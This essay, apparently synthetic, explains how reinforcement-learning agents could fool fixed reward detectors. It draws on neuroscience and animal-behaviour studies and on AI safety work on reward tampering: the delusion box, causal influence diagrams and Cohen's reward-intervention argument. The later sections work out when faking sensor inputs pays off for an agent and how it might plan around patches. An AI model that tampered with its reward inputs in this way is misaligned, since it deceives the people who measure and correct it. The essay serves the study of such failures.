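# How a capable agent can fake the inputs of its built-in reward detectors

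## Built-in reward detectors and what it means to fool them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward that is higher when things go well, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The idea began in the psychology of animal learning, and engineers now use it to train programs that play games or control robots. In an animal or a robot, some mechanism has to produce the reward using only what the sensors detect, though textbooks usually take the reward as given. The tongue responds to sugar and the eye to the shape of a face, so the reward has to be based on signs like these, because no organ measures nourishment or friendship directly.

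A built-in, or innate, *detector* is a circuit or program that raises or lowers reward in response to sensory input and does not change with learning. Its *target state* is the condition of the world it is there to indicate, and its *cue* is the sensory pattern it responds to. A *channel* is any route by which evidence reaches the reward computation, such as a camera, a microphone or a nerve from the gut. For sweetness, the target state is a body taking in energy, the cue is a taste and the channel is the tongue. An artificial sweetener produces the cue without the energy. Such a mismatch matters much more if the agent can produce it on purpose than if it happens now and then by chance.

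### The detector and the two parts that learn

To fool its reward detectors deliberately, an agent needs two more parts, both learned. The *world model* predicts what will happen and interprets observations. The *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead, so the agent can weigh plans before carrying them out.

Roughly speaking, the agent considers possible plans, the world model predicts where each plan leads, and the value function scores each prediction. The agent acts on the plan that scores best. The sensors deliver new input only after the agent acts, and the detector turns that input into actual reward. If the reward differs from the value function's estimate, a learning rule shifts the estimate towards it. After many rounds, the value function roughly tracks what the detector rewards, while the detector itself stays unchanged.

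Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that brains have this layout. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, to a "Learning Subsystem" that starts life producing useless output and improves with experience. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem", which holds innate drives and reflexes and sends reward and other teaching signals to the learning part. Byrnes compares its contents to the rules in tax software that attach a particular form for a particular state, since each is a narrow instruction written for one job. In an example he calls oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem might issue reward for burying nuts and a human's for social status, and much the same learning algorithm would then produce very different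 animals.

The Steering Subsystem has its own sensory processing. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, and taste signals go to both the gustatory cortex and a nucleus in the medulla. Byrnes thinks any builder of such an agent would want this duplication, though the neuroscientist David Linden has taken it for clumsy design. In Byrnes's example, a mouse runs away when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its visual field, because that often means a diving bird. Genes have to connect some detector of expanding dark blobs to the running. They can't use the visual cortex, because it learns its patterns from scratch and nothing determines in advance which neurons will store this pattern, or whether any will. So the innate reaction needs a detector outside the learning part.

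That detector's independence also means that it has no direct access to what the animal learns. Byrnes gives debt, popularity and soy sauce as examples of concepts that the Steering Subsystem lacks unless some further mechanism supplies them.

All of this is Byrnes's hypothesis, and neuroscientists disagree about its foundation. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he counts computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly as likely allies. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents, since they hold that the cortex comes with innate modules. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The dispute bears on how crude innate detectors have to be. If Pinker's side is right, evolution could perhaps tie reward to richer concepts than a blob or a taste, making the detectors harder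 to fool. Either way, the problem remains as long as some reward comes from circuits that learning does not rewrite and that use less information than the whole animal can obtain.

"Fixed" is also a little too strong for a brain. As the Asterisk essay points out, the hypothalamus and brainstem can still rewire somewhat, though far less than the cortex. A fixed rule can also produce different outputs. For example, food is more rewarding when an animal is hungry, even though the rule itself stays the same from one meal to the next.

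### From the world to the reward

The chain from world to reward is short enough to write in symbols. Let *s* be the state of the world and *a* the agent's action. Together they produce an observation *x*, which is everything that the sensors deliver to the detector at that moment:

*x* = *O*(*s*, *a*)

The action belongs in the formula because the agent moves things about, including its own sensors. The detector is a fixed function *d*, and the reward is its output:

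*r* = *d*(*x*) = *d*(*O*(*s*, *a*))

Let *g*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the target state holds after the action and 0 otherwise. The formula for *r* doesn't include *g*. The state of the world affects the reward only through *x*, so two situations that produce the same observation produce the same reward, even when *g* is 1 in one and 0 in the other.

Both the sensors and the detector discard information. A camera records light but not a person's mood, and the detector then reduces the whole image to a single number. A printed face and a living one produce images with different shadows and movement, yet a simple detector may return the same number for both. A forgery therefore only has to get the right number from *d*, which is often much easier than producing an identical *x*.

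The usual formalism, the Markov decision process, tends to hide this because it attaches a reward directly to each state of the world, as if the state were open to inspection. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed* reward, the number the agent receives. The observed reward comes from what they call the reward process: a program that computes reward, a mechanism that collects sensory data for it, and perhaps some way for a user to update it. In their terms, *g* would serve as an intended reward and *d*(*x*) is the observed one.

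The formula *r* = *d*(*x*) simplifies Byrnes's full theory of the brain, which also includes learned circuits that pass predictions to the Steering Subsystem. In that theory, human reward depends partly on what a person is thinking. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and says that almost every reward function in the technical literature is of this type. The reward from a detector that reads only a camera is behaviorist in this sense.

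### A robot and a smile

Suppose a company builds a household robot to make people happy. Happiness is hard to measure, so the engineers install a camera and a program that returns 1 when the image contains a smiling person and 0 otherwise. The owner comes home in a bad mood.

The robot could cheer the owner up, which is the *intended behaviour*. It cooks a good dinner, the owner relaxes and smiles, light from the smile reaches the camera, and the program returns 1. Every link in the chain works correctly, and *g* is also 1.

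The robot could instead hold a photograph of a smiling person in front of the lens. The owner is as miserable as before, but the image contains a smile, so the program returns 1. This is *spoofing*, which means acting so that a detector receives its cue although the target state is absent. Nothing in the robot has broken, and the detector's original code is running correctly on the image it received.

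The robot could instead find the place in memory that holds the reward and write a 1 there, or a million. This is *wireheading*, which means acting directly on the reward signal or the reward circuit. The name refers to wires in the brain. In the 1954 experiments of Olds and Milner, which Everitt and colleagues cite, rats with an electrode in a pleasure centre pressed a lever to stimulate it and neglected food and sleep. A wireheading agent needs no cue, so it can ignore *x*. The detector's scale no longer limits its reward, whereas the robot with the photograph can get only a 1 per image.

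Some authors also call the photograph "wireheading". Everitt and colleagues call the overwriting "reward function tampering" and the photograph "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function and the input is the information that function receives about the world. They treat the two as separate problems with separate remedies. Locking the robot's memory, for example, would stop the overwriting, but the photograph would still work.

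A case that fits less neatly is the robot that slips a euphoric drug into the owner's tea. The smile is real. So, in a way, is the happiness, but it isn't the happiness that the engineers had in mind. Whether this counts as spoofing depends on how one describes the target state. If the target is a person in a good mood, the drug achieves it, and the fault lies with whoever chose that target. If the target is a person whose evening has gone well, the robot has produced the cue without the state. (A drug that merely pulled the facial muscles into a smile would be spoofing on either description.)

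Everitt and colleagues face the same problem of where to draw the line. They don't count mere "gaming" of a reward function as tampering, but they would count social media algorithms that alter users' emotions to collect more "likes" when their intended task is to serve useful content. They mention this behavior as a hypothesis. The users would be part of the process that produces the reward, as the owner is here. The drug also differs from the photograph because a better camera might reject the photograph but would still correctly detect the drugged owner's smile.

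### Why the gap widens as the agent learns

A newly built robot may collect some reward when it happens to pass a cheerful poster, but it can't yet plan to fool its detector because it has no concept of a photograph or a person.

As the robot gains experience, it learns to distinguish things that the detector treats as the same. It learns that photographs are flat and don't answer when it speaks to them, and that people come home at six. The robot can combine what it sees now with what it heard a minute ago and what happened last week, while the detector applies a fixed rule to a single image. After a year, the robot may be nearly certain whether its owner is happy, but the detector will be no more accurate than it was on delivery. The knowledge that lets the robot recognise a photograph as a fake also lets it use one to fool the detector, because it includes the fact that the detector responds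 to both people and photographs.

This undermines the ordinary way of judging a detector, because a reliability figure holds only for a certain pattern of behaviour, and the agent can adopt another. Suppose the engineers test their detector in a hundred homes and find that, when it reports a smile, the person is happy 98 times in 100. That figure describes the images that family life happens to produce, which depend partly on what the robot does. If the robot learns what the failures had in common and reproduces that all day, the figure can fall close to zero without any change in the detector.

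Everitt and colleagues expect all kinds of tampering to become more common as agents get better at planning and at predicting what would happen in new situations. They leave open how much understanding tampering requires, perhaps rightly, since a robot that stumbles on the photograph by trial and error could form the habit of using it without knowing why it works. With a world model, the robot can think of the photograph before it has tried one, and of a better one if the first fails.

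A capable agent would understand what its designers meant, but that doesn't help by itself either. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes stresses that understanding an intention is different from adopting it. The robot may know that the engineers wanted happy people and would be dismayed by the photograph. That knowledge is in its world model, and *d* doesn't receive it as an input. Whether the robot would then prefer the photograph is a separate question that depends on its value function.

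Engineers can watch for misbehaviour and patch the reward program, and Byrnes agrees that this has worked well so far. He expects it to fail once agents can foresee the patch and plan around it. Paul Christiano has suggested a reward function that becomes smarter in parallel with the agent. In the essay on "behaviorist" rewards, Byrnes concedes that AI assistants of comparable ability might keep an agent in training from straying very far, but he worries that they would still miss something and that the agent would learn to care about not getting caught. He also doubts that training a detector on many labelled examples would solve the problem, because trained classifiers give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs and a learning agent will find those inputs. These are predictions about future systems, and a detector that improves quickly enough could still catch most crude tricks. Animals can't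 update their detectors this quickly, because innate detectors change over generations while an animal's world model changes within its lifetime.

### Fooling oneself and being fooled

Outsiders can trick detectors too. A visiting child might hold the same photograph up to the robot's camera, and the program would return the same 1. The detector can't distinguish this from the agent's own trick, but the rest of the agent plays a very different role in the two cases.

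When the child holds up the photograph, the robot's world model may register the small hand at the edge of the picture, and an engineer could design the robot to discount the reward in such cases. When the robot holds up the photograph itself, it has used its world model to help plan the trick, and the learned part of the agent contains no false belief. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that the agent is "fooling itself", because it fools only the detector.

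The robot also has advantages that few outsiders share. It is always within reach of its own camera and can point it where it likes. It can try one picture after another and learn at once from the reward which of them worked, while the child has to guess.

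## What evolved detectors respond to, and what fools them

How good a forgery has to be depends on what the detector responds to. The robot's engineers could train their program on a million photographs of smiling people. A genome has to specify evolved detectors before the animal has seen anything, which restricts them much more.

### Why genes can specify only crude patterns

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives an example in which Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, and you feel a rush of pleasure. To understand the remark, you need learned concepts of Jun, Xiu and flattery. Byrnes pictures the learned part of the brain as a vast table of unlabelled entries, in which one numbered pattern implies another with a certain confidence. An innate circuit has to respond to the state of this table that means "Xiu likes me" and not to the one that means "Xiu likes soup".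 Byrnes calls the problem of how it does this the *symbol grounding problem*.

As with the mouse and the diving bird, genes can't pick out the right neurons in advance. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help much, because a learning rule needs a signal that marks the correct answers, and an innate circuit has to produce that signal without understanding the remark.

Genes can connect a circuit to the senses because the nerve from the eye or the tongue goes to much the same place in every member of a species. An innate circuit can therefore respond to things that can be defined near the sense organs, such as a dark patch above a light one, a jerky kind of motion, the pitch of a cry or a molecule in the air. Byrnes's examples include a skittering spider, the smell of rotten food and, for a male dog, the smell of a female in heat. In vision, he expects such circuits to detect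 "relatively simple patterns of blobs and motion textures", and to be much less capable than a modern image classifier. A circuit that evolved because of venomous spiders will also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it will miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. Learned predictors can later extend the reaction to the mere mention of a spider, but their training starts from the crude circuit.

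A crude detector can still be specific. Zebrafish larvae have a dedicated neural pathway for small moving prey, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) cite it in *Face detection mechanisms* as a case where biologists know the wiring behind an innate visual response. Faces are harder to detect than moving specks, and they have become the main test of how much a genome can specify.

### Three squares in the shape of a face

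Human newborns turn towards faces within minutes of birth. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975), Goren, Sarty and Wu moved drawings past 40 infants with a median age of nine minutes. The infants turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank.

Psychologists largely ignored the result, partly because one-month-olds seemed to show no such preference. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a repeat of the experiment with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average. An experimenter held each baby on her lap and moved a white, head-shaped board slowly to one side. She could see only the unmarked back of the board, so she couldn't favour one pattern. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Most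 of the effect came from there being any pattern at all, and the facial arrangement added less.

Later experimenters left out nearly everything that makes a face look human. Umilta, Simion and Valenza, in *Newborn's Preference for Faces* (1996), used a white head shape with three black squares on it. Twenty newborns, one to six days old, looked for 55.6 seconds when the squares were arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and for 32.8 seconds when the arrangement was upside down. In another experiment, the upside-down squares had stripes that suited newborn eyesight especially well, but 15 babies still looked longer at the plain squares arranged like a face (79.5 seconds against 49.1).

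Morton and Johnson concluded that infants have two mechanisms. "Conspec" is innate and directs the baby's gaze using rough information about where the features of a face lie. "Conlern" learns what particular faces look like and begins to influence looking at about two months. This would explain why newborns follow faces, and why ten-week-olds, but not five-week-olds, prefer faces in a test of how long they look at still pictures.

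Simion later came to doubt the face template that her 1996 experiments had supported. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, argue that newborns prefer patterns with more in the upper half, and patterns whose contents match their outline. Faces happen to have both properties. Their best evidence is that newborns look longer at a scrambled face with its features crowded into the top than at a real face. By three months, infants prefer the real one. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that neither chicks nor human newborns show a general bias towards top-heavy patterns, and that several such biases would have to act together to explain the data, which would more or less amount to a face detector. The two sides therefore disagree about what the circuit is for. On either account, a few dark shapes on a pale oval will trigger it, and on Simion's account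 the pattern that triggers it most strongly isn't a face.

### What the midbrain recordings leave of the template

The superior colliculus is an obvious place to look for a face template, if one exists. This midbrain area handles innate vision in Byrnes's scheme and also directs the eyes. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, recorded from 146 of its neurons in two adult monkeys. The monkeys saw line drawings of eyes, eyebrows and a mouth, arranged either as a face or at random inside the outline of a circle, square, star or rice scoop. The neurons responded sooner and more strongly to the face arrangements, whatever the outline and whether the lines were white on black or black on white. The combined activity of neurons that respond to the centre of gaze began to differ between faces and other patterns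 within 50 milliseconds.

The experiment doesn't show that this apparent template is innate. The subjects were adults who had seen faces all their lives, and the experimenters had trained them to tell these drawings apart. The neurons also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas newborns prefer upright ones. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think it may be premature to call such responses face-specific.

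In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023, published in *Neuron* in 2024), Yu, Katz and colleagues showed two macaques 150 photographs of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects, with the categories matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. About half of the 222 neurons distinguished between categories 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and nearly all of those preferred faces. A simple classifier using the neurons' activity at that moment could tell faces from other things about 80 percent of the time.

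Yu and colleagues then tested how the signal reaches the colliculus. They recorded from 114 neurons there while a drug silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and the visual cortex. The neurons' visual responses almost disappeared, both to faces and to everything else, even though the fast, direct route from the retina to the colliculus was still open. Anatomists had long supposed that this route carried the signal. No known connection runs from the relay to the colliculus, so the signal probably passes through the primary visual cortex first.

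This weakens the case for an innate detector that works without the cortex, at least in adult monkeys. I think it does much less to weaken the case for a crude innate detector. Monkeys are born with a map of the visual field in the primary visual cortex, so a circuit could find "dark patch, upper left" at a predictable location there, but it could never find "Xiu" that way. Yu and colleagues also built a computer model from simple filters for edges at various angles and sizes, like those of early visual cortex. Without needing a concept of a person, the model separated faces from other pictures about as well as the colliculus did.

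The evidence is mixed on whether the wiring is there at birth. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, a neuroscientist outside the team says that the same recordings in newborn monkeys would settle the question. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques that were raised without seeing a face, by experimenters who wore masks when feeding them. These macaques never developed the cortical areas that normally specialise in faces, and they took no particular interest in faces. But *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised without faces did prefer them. The strongest direct evidence for an innate detector comes from birds. Kobylkov and Vallortigara's group recorded from young chicks that had never seen a face and found neurons that responded strongly to three blobs arranged like a face, and much less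 when the blobs were inverted or lopsided.

So some vertebrates probably have a rough innate face detector, but its location in newborn primates is unknown, and it may rely on early cortex. It may also respond to more than a simple pattern of three squares. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found that one group of neurons in that region responded quickly to threatening expressions and another responded later to fearful ones, though experience could have shaped those preferences.

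### How a goose comes to follow a boot

Filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to its mother, combines a crude detector with a much better one. It happens during a limited period, which Byrnes gives as 13 to 16 hours after hatching for geese. Domestic chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours.

During this period an innate detector draws the bird towards anything roughly suitable. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), a review of work on chicks, reports that they approach a stuffed jungle fowl without ever having seen one, apparently because of its head and neck. They also approach a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, though polecats eat chickens. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that movement and sound attract them most.

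While the chick stays near the object, part of its forebrain learns what the object looks like. A chick can't imprint without that region. Four 50-minute sessions are enough for an intact chick to tell one stuffed jungle fowl from another that closely resembles it. In Byrnes's sketch of how the two parts might connect, the crude detector sends the learned recogniser a teaching signal that in effect labels whatever the bird is seeing as its mother. The recogniser's output then drives a reward for being near that thing. When the imprinting period ends, the teaching signal stops and the recogniser keeps what it has learned.

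Suppose a gosling hatches in a yard with no goose, only a farmer in rubber boots. The gosling's detector responds to the boots because they are large, move at its height and make noise. Its recogniser then learns what the boots look like. By the time a goose turns up two days later, the gosling has already imprinted on the boots.

An imprinted preference can still change. McCabe describes chicks that were trained on a rotating red box or a blue cylinder and shown the other object the next day. Their preference for the first object weakened, though less so after longer training. The imprinting period can also reopen. According to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*, an injection of thyroid hormone makes chicks four to six days old imprintable again after about half an hour.

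This is a rather clever way to protect a crude detector. The detector matters most for a day or two, when the thing moving nearby is nearly always the mother and the bird knows too little to arrange a substitute. By the time the bird could seek out a substitute, such as a polecat, its attachment depends on a recogniser that can tell individuals apart. However, a single early mistake lasts, and stuffed birds can fool even the better recogniser.

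### Cues that work better than the real thing

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A hungry chick pecks at the bill, and the parent brings up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen presented newly hatched chicks with painted models to find out what triggered the pecking. The colour and shape of the head made almost no difference, and the chicks responded well to a bill with no head. In the experiments Tinbergen and Perdeck published in 1950, a thin red rod with three white bands near the end received about 26 percent more pecks than a realistic three-dimensional gull head. Tinbergen called such a cue a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial object that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural one does.

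In Tinbergen's first account, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He suspected that they had grown tired of the red-spotted model, because his team had shown it far more often than the others. He applied a correction that put red first, and later retellings left this out. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the work in *Tinbergen Revisited* (2009), using both the uneven schedule and a balanced one. They found that Tinbergen's suspicion was right, and that chicks preferred red when they saw the models equally often. The 26 percent figure for the rod is a separate finding, and a modest one given how famous it is.

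Other animals prefer stimuli that differ even more from those in nature. Oystercatchers normally lay three eggs but will choose a clutch of five, and they will try to sit on a giant egg rather than their own. Male silver-washed fritillaries, which are orange butterflies, find females partly by the flicker of their wings. They chased artificial flicker more eagerly the faster it went, far beyond the speed of any real wingbeat and up to about the limit of what their eyes can resolve.

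A detector that evolved for eggs can prefer an object that no bird has ever laid. Let *c* be the size of an object and *h*(*c*) the strength of the bird's response to it. Suppose that real eggs measure between 50 and 60 mm, and that the pebbles and broken shells a bird might confuse with them are mostly smaller. Birds that respond strongly to small objects waste time on pebbles, so selection lowers *h*(*c*) for sizes below 50 mm. It keeps *h*(*c*) high between 50 and 60 mm. Nests contain nothing larger than 60 mm, so selection does not act on the bird's response to objects above that size.

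The simplest circuit that meets these demands responds more strongly as size increases. Making the response fall above 60 would take extra wiring, which selection wouldn't favour until oversized eggs became a problem. The response therefore peaks where the sense organ or the circuit reaches its limit, as it apparently does in the fritillary.

Learned responses can shift in a similar way. In 1959, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of 555. When he then tested them with a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540, which was further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one was. A detector that only has to separate two classes responds most strongly to examples that exaggerate the difference between them.

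An agent that wants to spoof its own detector therefore needn't copy nature. It can look for whatever produces the highest output, which usually won't be a copy of the real thing. The scrambled, top-heavy face that newborns prefer to a real one may be a human example. Kobylkov and Vallortigara call the schematic face a "supernormal" stimulus in passing.

Not every detector responds most strongly to inputs far outside the natural range. If large fakes are common and harmful, selection can act against the response to them, and some cues, such as body temperature, are harmful when either too high or too low. The argument predicts a supernormal stimulus only where there was no selection against responding to one.

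### Pictures, films and virtual rooms

Tinbergen's chicks didn't make the rod that fooled them, but people make such things for themselves in enormous quantities. Pornography is the plainest example. The target state is a willing partner, the cue is the sight and sound of one, and the viewer fakes the cue with a screen. Horror films similarly fake the cues of threat, and sitcoms with laughter tracks fake the cues of company.

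It isn't clear how much of this depends on innate visual circuits. An erotic story contains no visual cue except print, so it has to work through learned associations. But other primates are also drawn to some social pictures. In *Monkeys Pay Per View* (2005), Deaner, Khera and Platt let thirsty male macaques choose between pictures that each came with some juice. The monkeys gave up juice to look at the hindquarters of females or the faces of dominant males, and needed extra juice to look at subordinates.

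Knowledge can't simply switch a detector off. People know that the actors in a film aren't in the room, but they still respond to them and pay to watch. Darwin tested this on himself in the 1870s or a little before. He put his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the zoo, determined not to flinch, but when the snake struck he jumped back a yard or two.

Virtual reality allows better-controlled versions. In *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments* (2002), Meehan, Insko and colleagues had people walk from an ordinary virtual room to the edge of a virtual drop of about six metres. Their hearts sped up, although they knew they were standing on a laboratory floor. The effect was stronger when a low wooden ledge under their feet let them feel an edge as well as see one.

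People also respond to social cues they know are fake. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) asked 34 people to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrong. All of them knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real. Eleven communicated with her only by text. The other 23 could see and hear her as she complained and then demanded to stop, and they tended to feel, behave and react physically as if she were a person in distress. Since both groups knew she wasn't real, the difference in their responses must come from seeing and hearing her. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) had people play a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Being left out hurt even those who had been told beforehand that a computer controlled the other players.

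Knowing that a scene is fake can weaken the body's response to it. In the 1960s the psychologist Richard Lazarus and colleagues showed students a safety film with gruesome accidents in a woodworking shop. Students who were first told that the accidents were staged and that nobody was hurt still reacted, but their bodies showed less stress than those of students who weren't told this.

In Byrnes's sketch of why toddlers fear strangers, an innate circuit responds to an unfamiliar adult with fear by default, but it also receives learned predictions, and a confident prediction of safety can calm the reaction. He offers this more as an exercise than as a finding. If something like it is right, knowing that a cue is fake reaches the innate circuit only as a prediction about how one will feel. A person can therefore be certain that a snake is behind glass and still predict, correctly, that its strike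 will be frightening.

Repetition seems to weaken some of these responses more reliably than knowing that the stimulus is fake. O'Donohue and Geer (1985), in *The Habituation of Sexual Arousal*, found that men's arousal declined more when the erotic material stayed the same than when it varied. When a viewer has grown bored with one picture, a different picture will often restore the response without a real partner.

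## Whether a capable agent would choose to fake its inputs

People who switch pictures when they get bored are choosing to fool their own reward detectors. Many of them would still refuse a drug they expected to give them more pleasure than any picture. A capable artificial agent might or might not fake its inputs, depending largely on how it scores its plans. Some agents predict reward and choose the plan that leads to the most of it. Others use a value function shaped by experience, which can give a plan a low score even if the detector would reward it. The argument that an agent would fake its inputs is strongest for agents that predict reward directly, and theorists have worked it out in some detail.

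### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether an imaginary agent would use a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the agent and its world and applies a program to every observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes this program as part of each action. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns any observation into any other.

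The reinforcement learner receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can use the box to set that number to 1. The household robot with the smile detector would instead need to use the box to supply an image that the detector scores as 1. Both agents face the same choice between using the box and leaving it alone.

Let *p* be the agent's credence that it has a working box, and *q* the average reward it would earn honestly. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the comparison as two bounds. If the agent uses the box, it gets 1 when the box works and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so using the box is worth at least *p*. If the agent ignores the box, it gets *q* when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't, so ignoring the box is worth at most

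*qp* + (1 − *p*)

Using the box is therefore better once *p* > *qp* + (1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* > 1/(2 − *q*)

For *q* = 0.6 the threshold is about 0.71, and for *q* = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that does well honestly has to be more certain about the box before it switches. But exploration can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1, so any agent that earns less than a perfect reward eventually crosses the threshold.

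Most agents would switch much earlier. The bounds assume that honest work earns a perfect 1 in a world without a box, and that an agent which tries a box that isn't there never earns anything. Suppose instead that honest work earns *q* in either case, and that a failed attempt wastes only one of the *m* steps that the agent cares about. Trying the box is then worth *pm* + (1 − *p*)(*m* − 1)*q*, honest work is worth *mq*, and trying is better when

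*p* > *q* / (*m* − (*m* − 1)*q*)

With *q* = 0.6, an agent that looks one step ahead should test a trick only if its credence that the trick will work is at least 0.6. This threshold falls to 0.23 if the agent looks five steps ahead, and to about 0.015 at a hundred steps. So an agent with a long horizon should test a trick even if it expects the trick to fail.

Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs. The lack of a complete proof hardly matters for the reinforcement learner. By definition it takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so it would use a working box for faking its inputs as soon as one was available.

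Ring and Orseau also considered three agents with other aims. A goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations match some goal, and the payoff halves with each step of delay. If faking the matching observations takes three steps and producing them honestly takes eight, the agent does better with the box once *p* passes 1/32. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box show something monotonous. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Observations it chose itself rule out very few, so this agent alone has no reason to use the box all the time. Hibbard thinks this exception is too narrow to help, since people will want agents that do many things besides gather knowledge. He proposes computing reward from the agent's model of the world instead.

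Ring and Orseau compare a reinforcement learner that fakes its reward to a drug user, except that the agent stays lucid because it can change the reward and leave the rest of its observation alone. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their view of the world, so they can no longer see the real one. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to the human case.

### A path from the action to the sensor

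A box that can produce any observation is an extreme assumption. Everitt and colleagues use a more general method to find out whether an agent could have a reason to interfere with its sensors. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what influences what. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. In an ordinary task, the path runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward.

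For input tampering, they add a circle for how the observation depends on the state. In the robot's case, this circle would show whether a photograph is hanging in front of the lens. Arrows run from the agent's action to this circle, from the circle to the observation, and from the observation to the reward, a path that does not pass through the owner's mood.

Everitt and colleagues count a change in how an agent's observations relate to the world as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended. This excludes ordinary actions such as turning its head, which also change that relation. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

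The paper's worked example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and the detector gives reward for each diamond in the latest view of the goal area. Two special squares tamper with the view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The paper compares the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, because they move with the agent. Adding a fifth fake clears them all.

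The grid holds one real diamond. An honest agent moves up one square, pushes the diamond to the right into the goal area and stops. An agent that maximises reward visits the tampering square four times, then walks to the goal area and looks at it through a lens full of fake diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a path in the diagrams is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. They therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have a reason to tamper with its inputs. In the grid, the agent does have a reason, because four fake diamonds give more reward than one real diamond.

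An agent has less incentive to fake its reward detector's input if the detector shares a sensor with the rest of the agent. An agent that has covered its only camera with diamonds can no longer see where it is going, so it may lose reward later. If the detector has its own camera, the agent can keep faking that camera's input while watching the room through the other one. Brains fall somewhere between these cases because the midbrain and the cortex process vision separately but depend on the same eyes. Someone absorbed in a film therefore sees less of what is going on around them.

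### Testing whether reward follows the world or the camera

No real agent starts out with a diagram of its own sensors, so it would have to discover that faking their inputs works. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would run an experiment to find out. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

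In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately reports how good the world is. A camera films the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. After some experience, the agent can explain its rewards in two ways. On the *distant-state* model (Cohen's "distal" model), the reward equals the number on the box, while on the *nearby-signal* model (his "proximal" model), it equals the number in the camera's image. Both models fit the past rewards perfectly because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

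The two models predict different rewards when the camera sees something other than the number on the box. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent shows the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. The distant-state model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the nearby-signal model predicts 1. The agent tries it and receives 1, which refutes the distant-state model. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera sees.

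The magic box's measurement is perfect and the agent still has a reason to cover it up, so the usual explanation for such failures, that the designers measured the wrong thing, doesn't apply. Cohen therefore dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have avoided the problem. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical arrangement, which the agent may be able to interfere with.

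The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the nearby-signal model.
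4. It can test one model against the other cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why a feat is impossible, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

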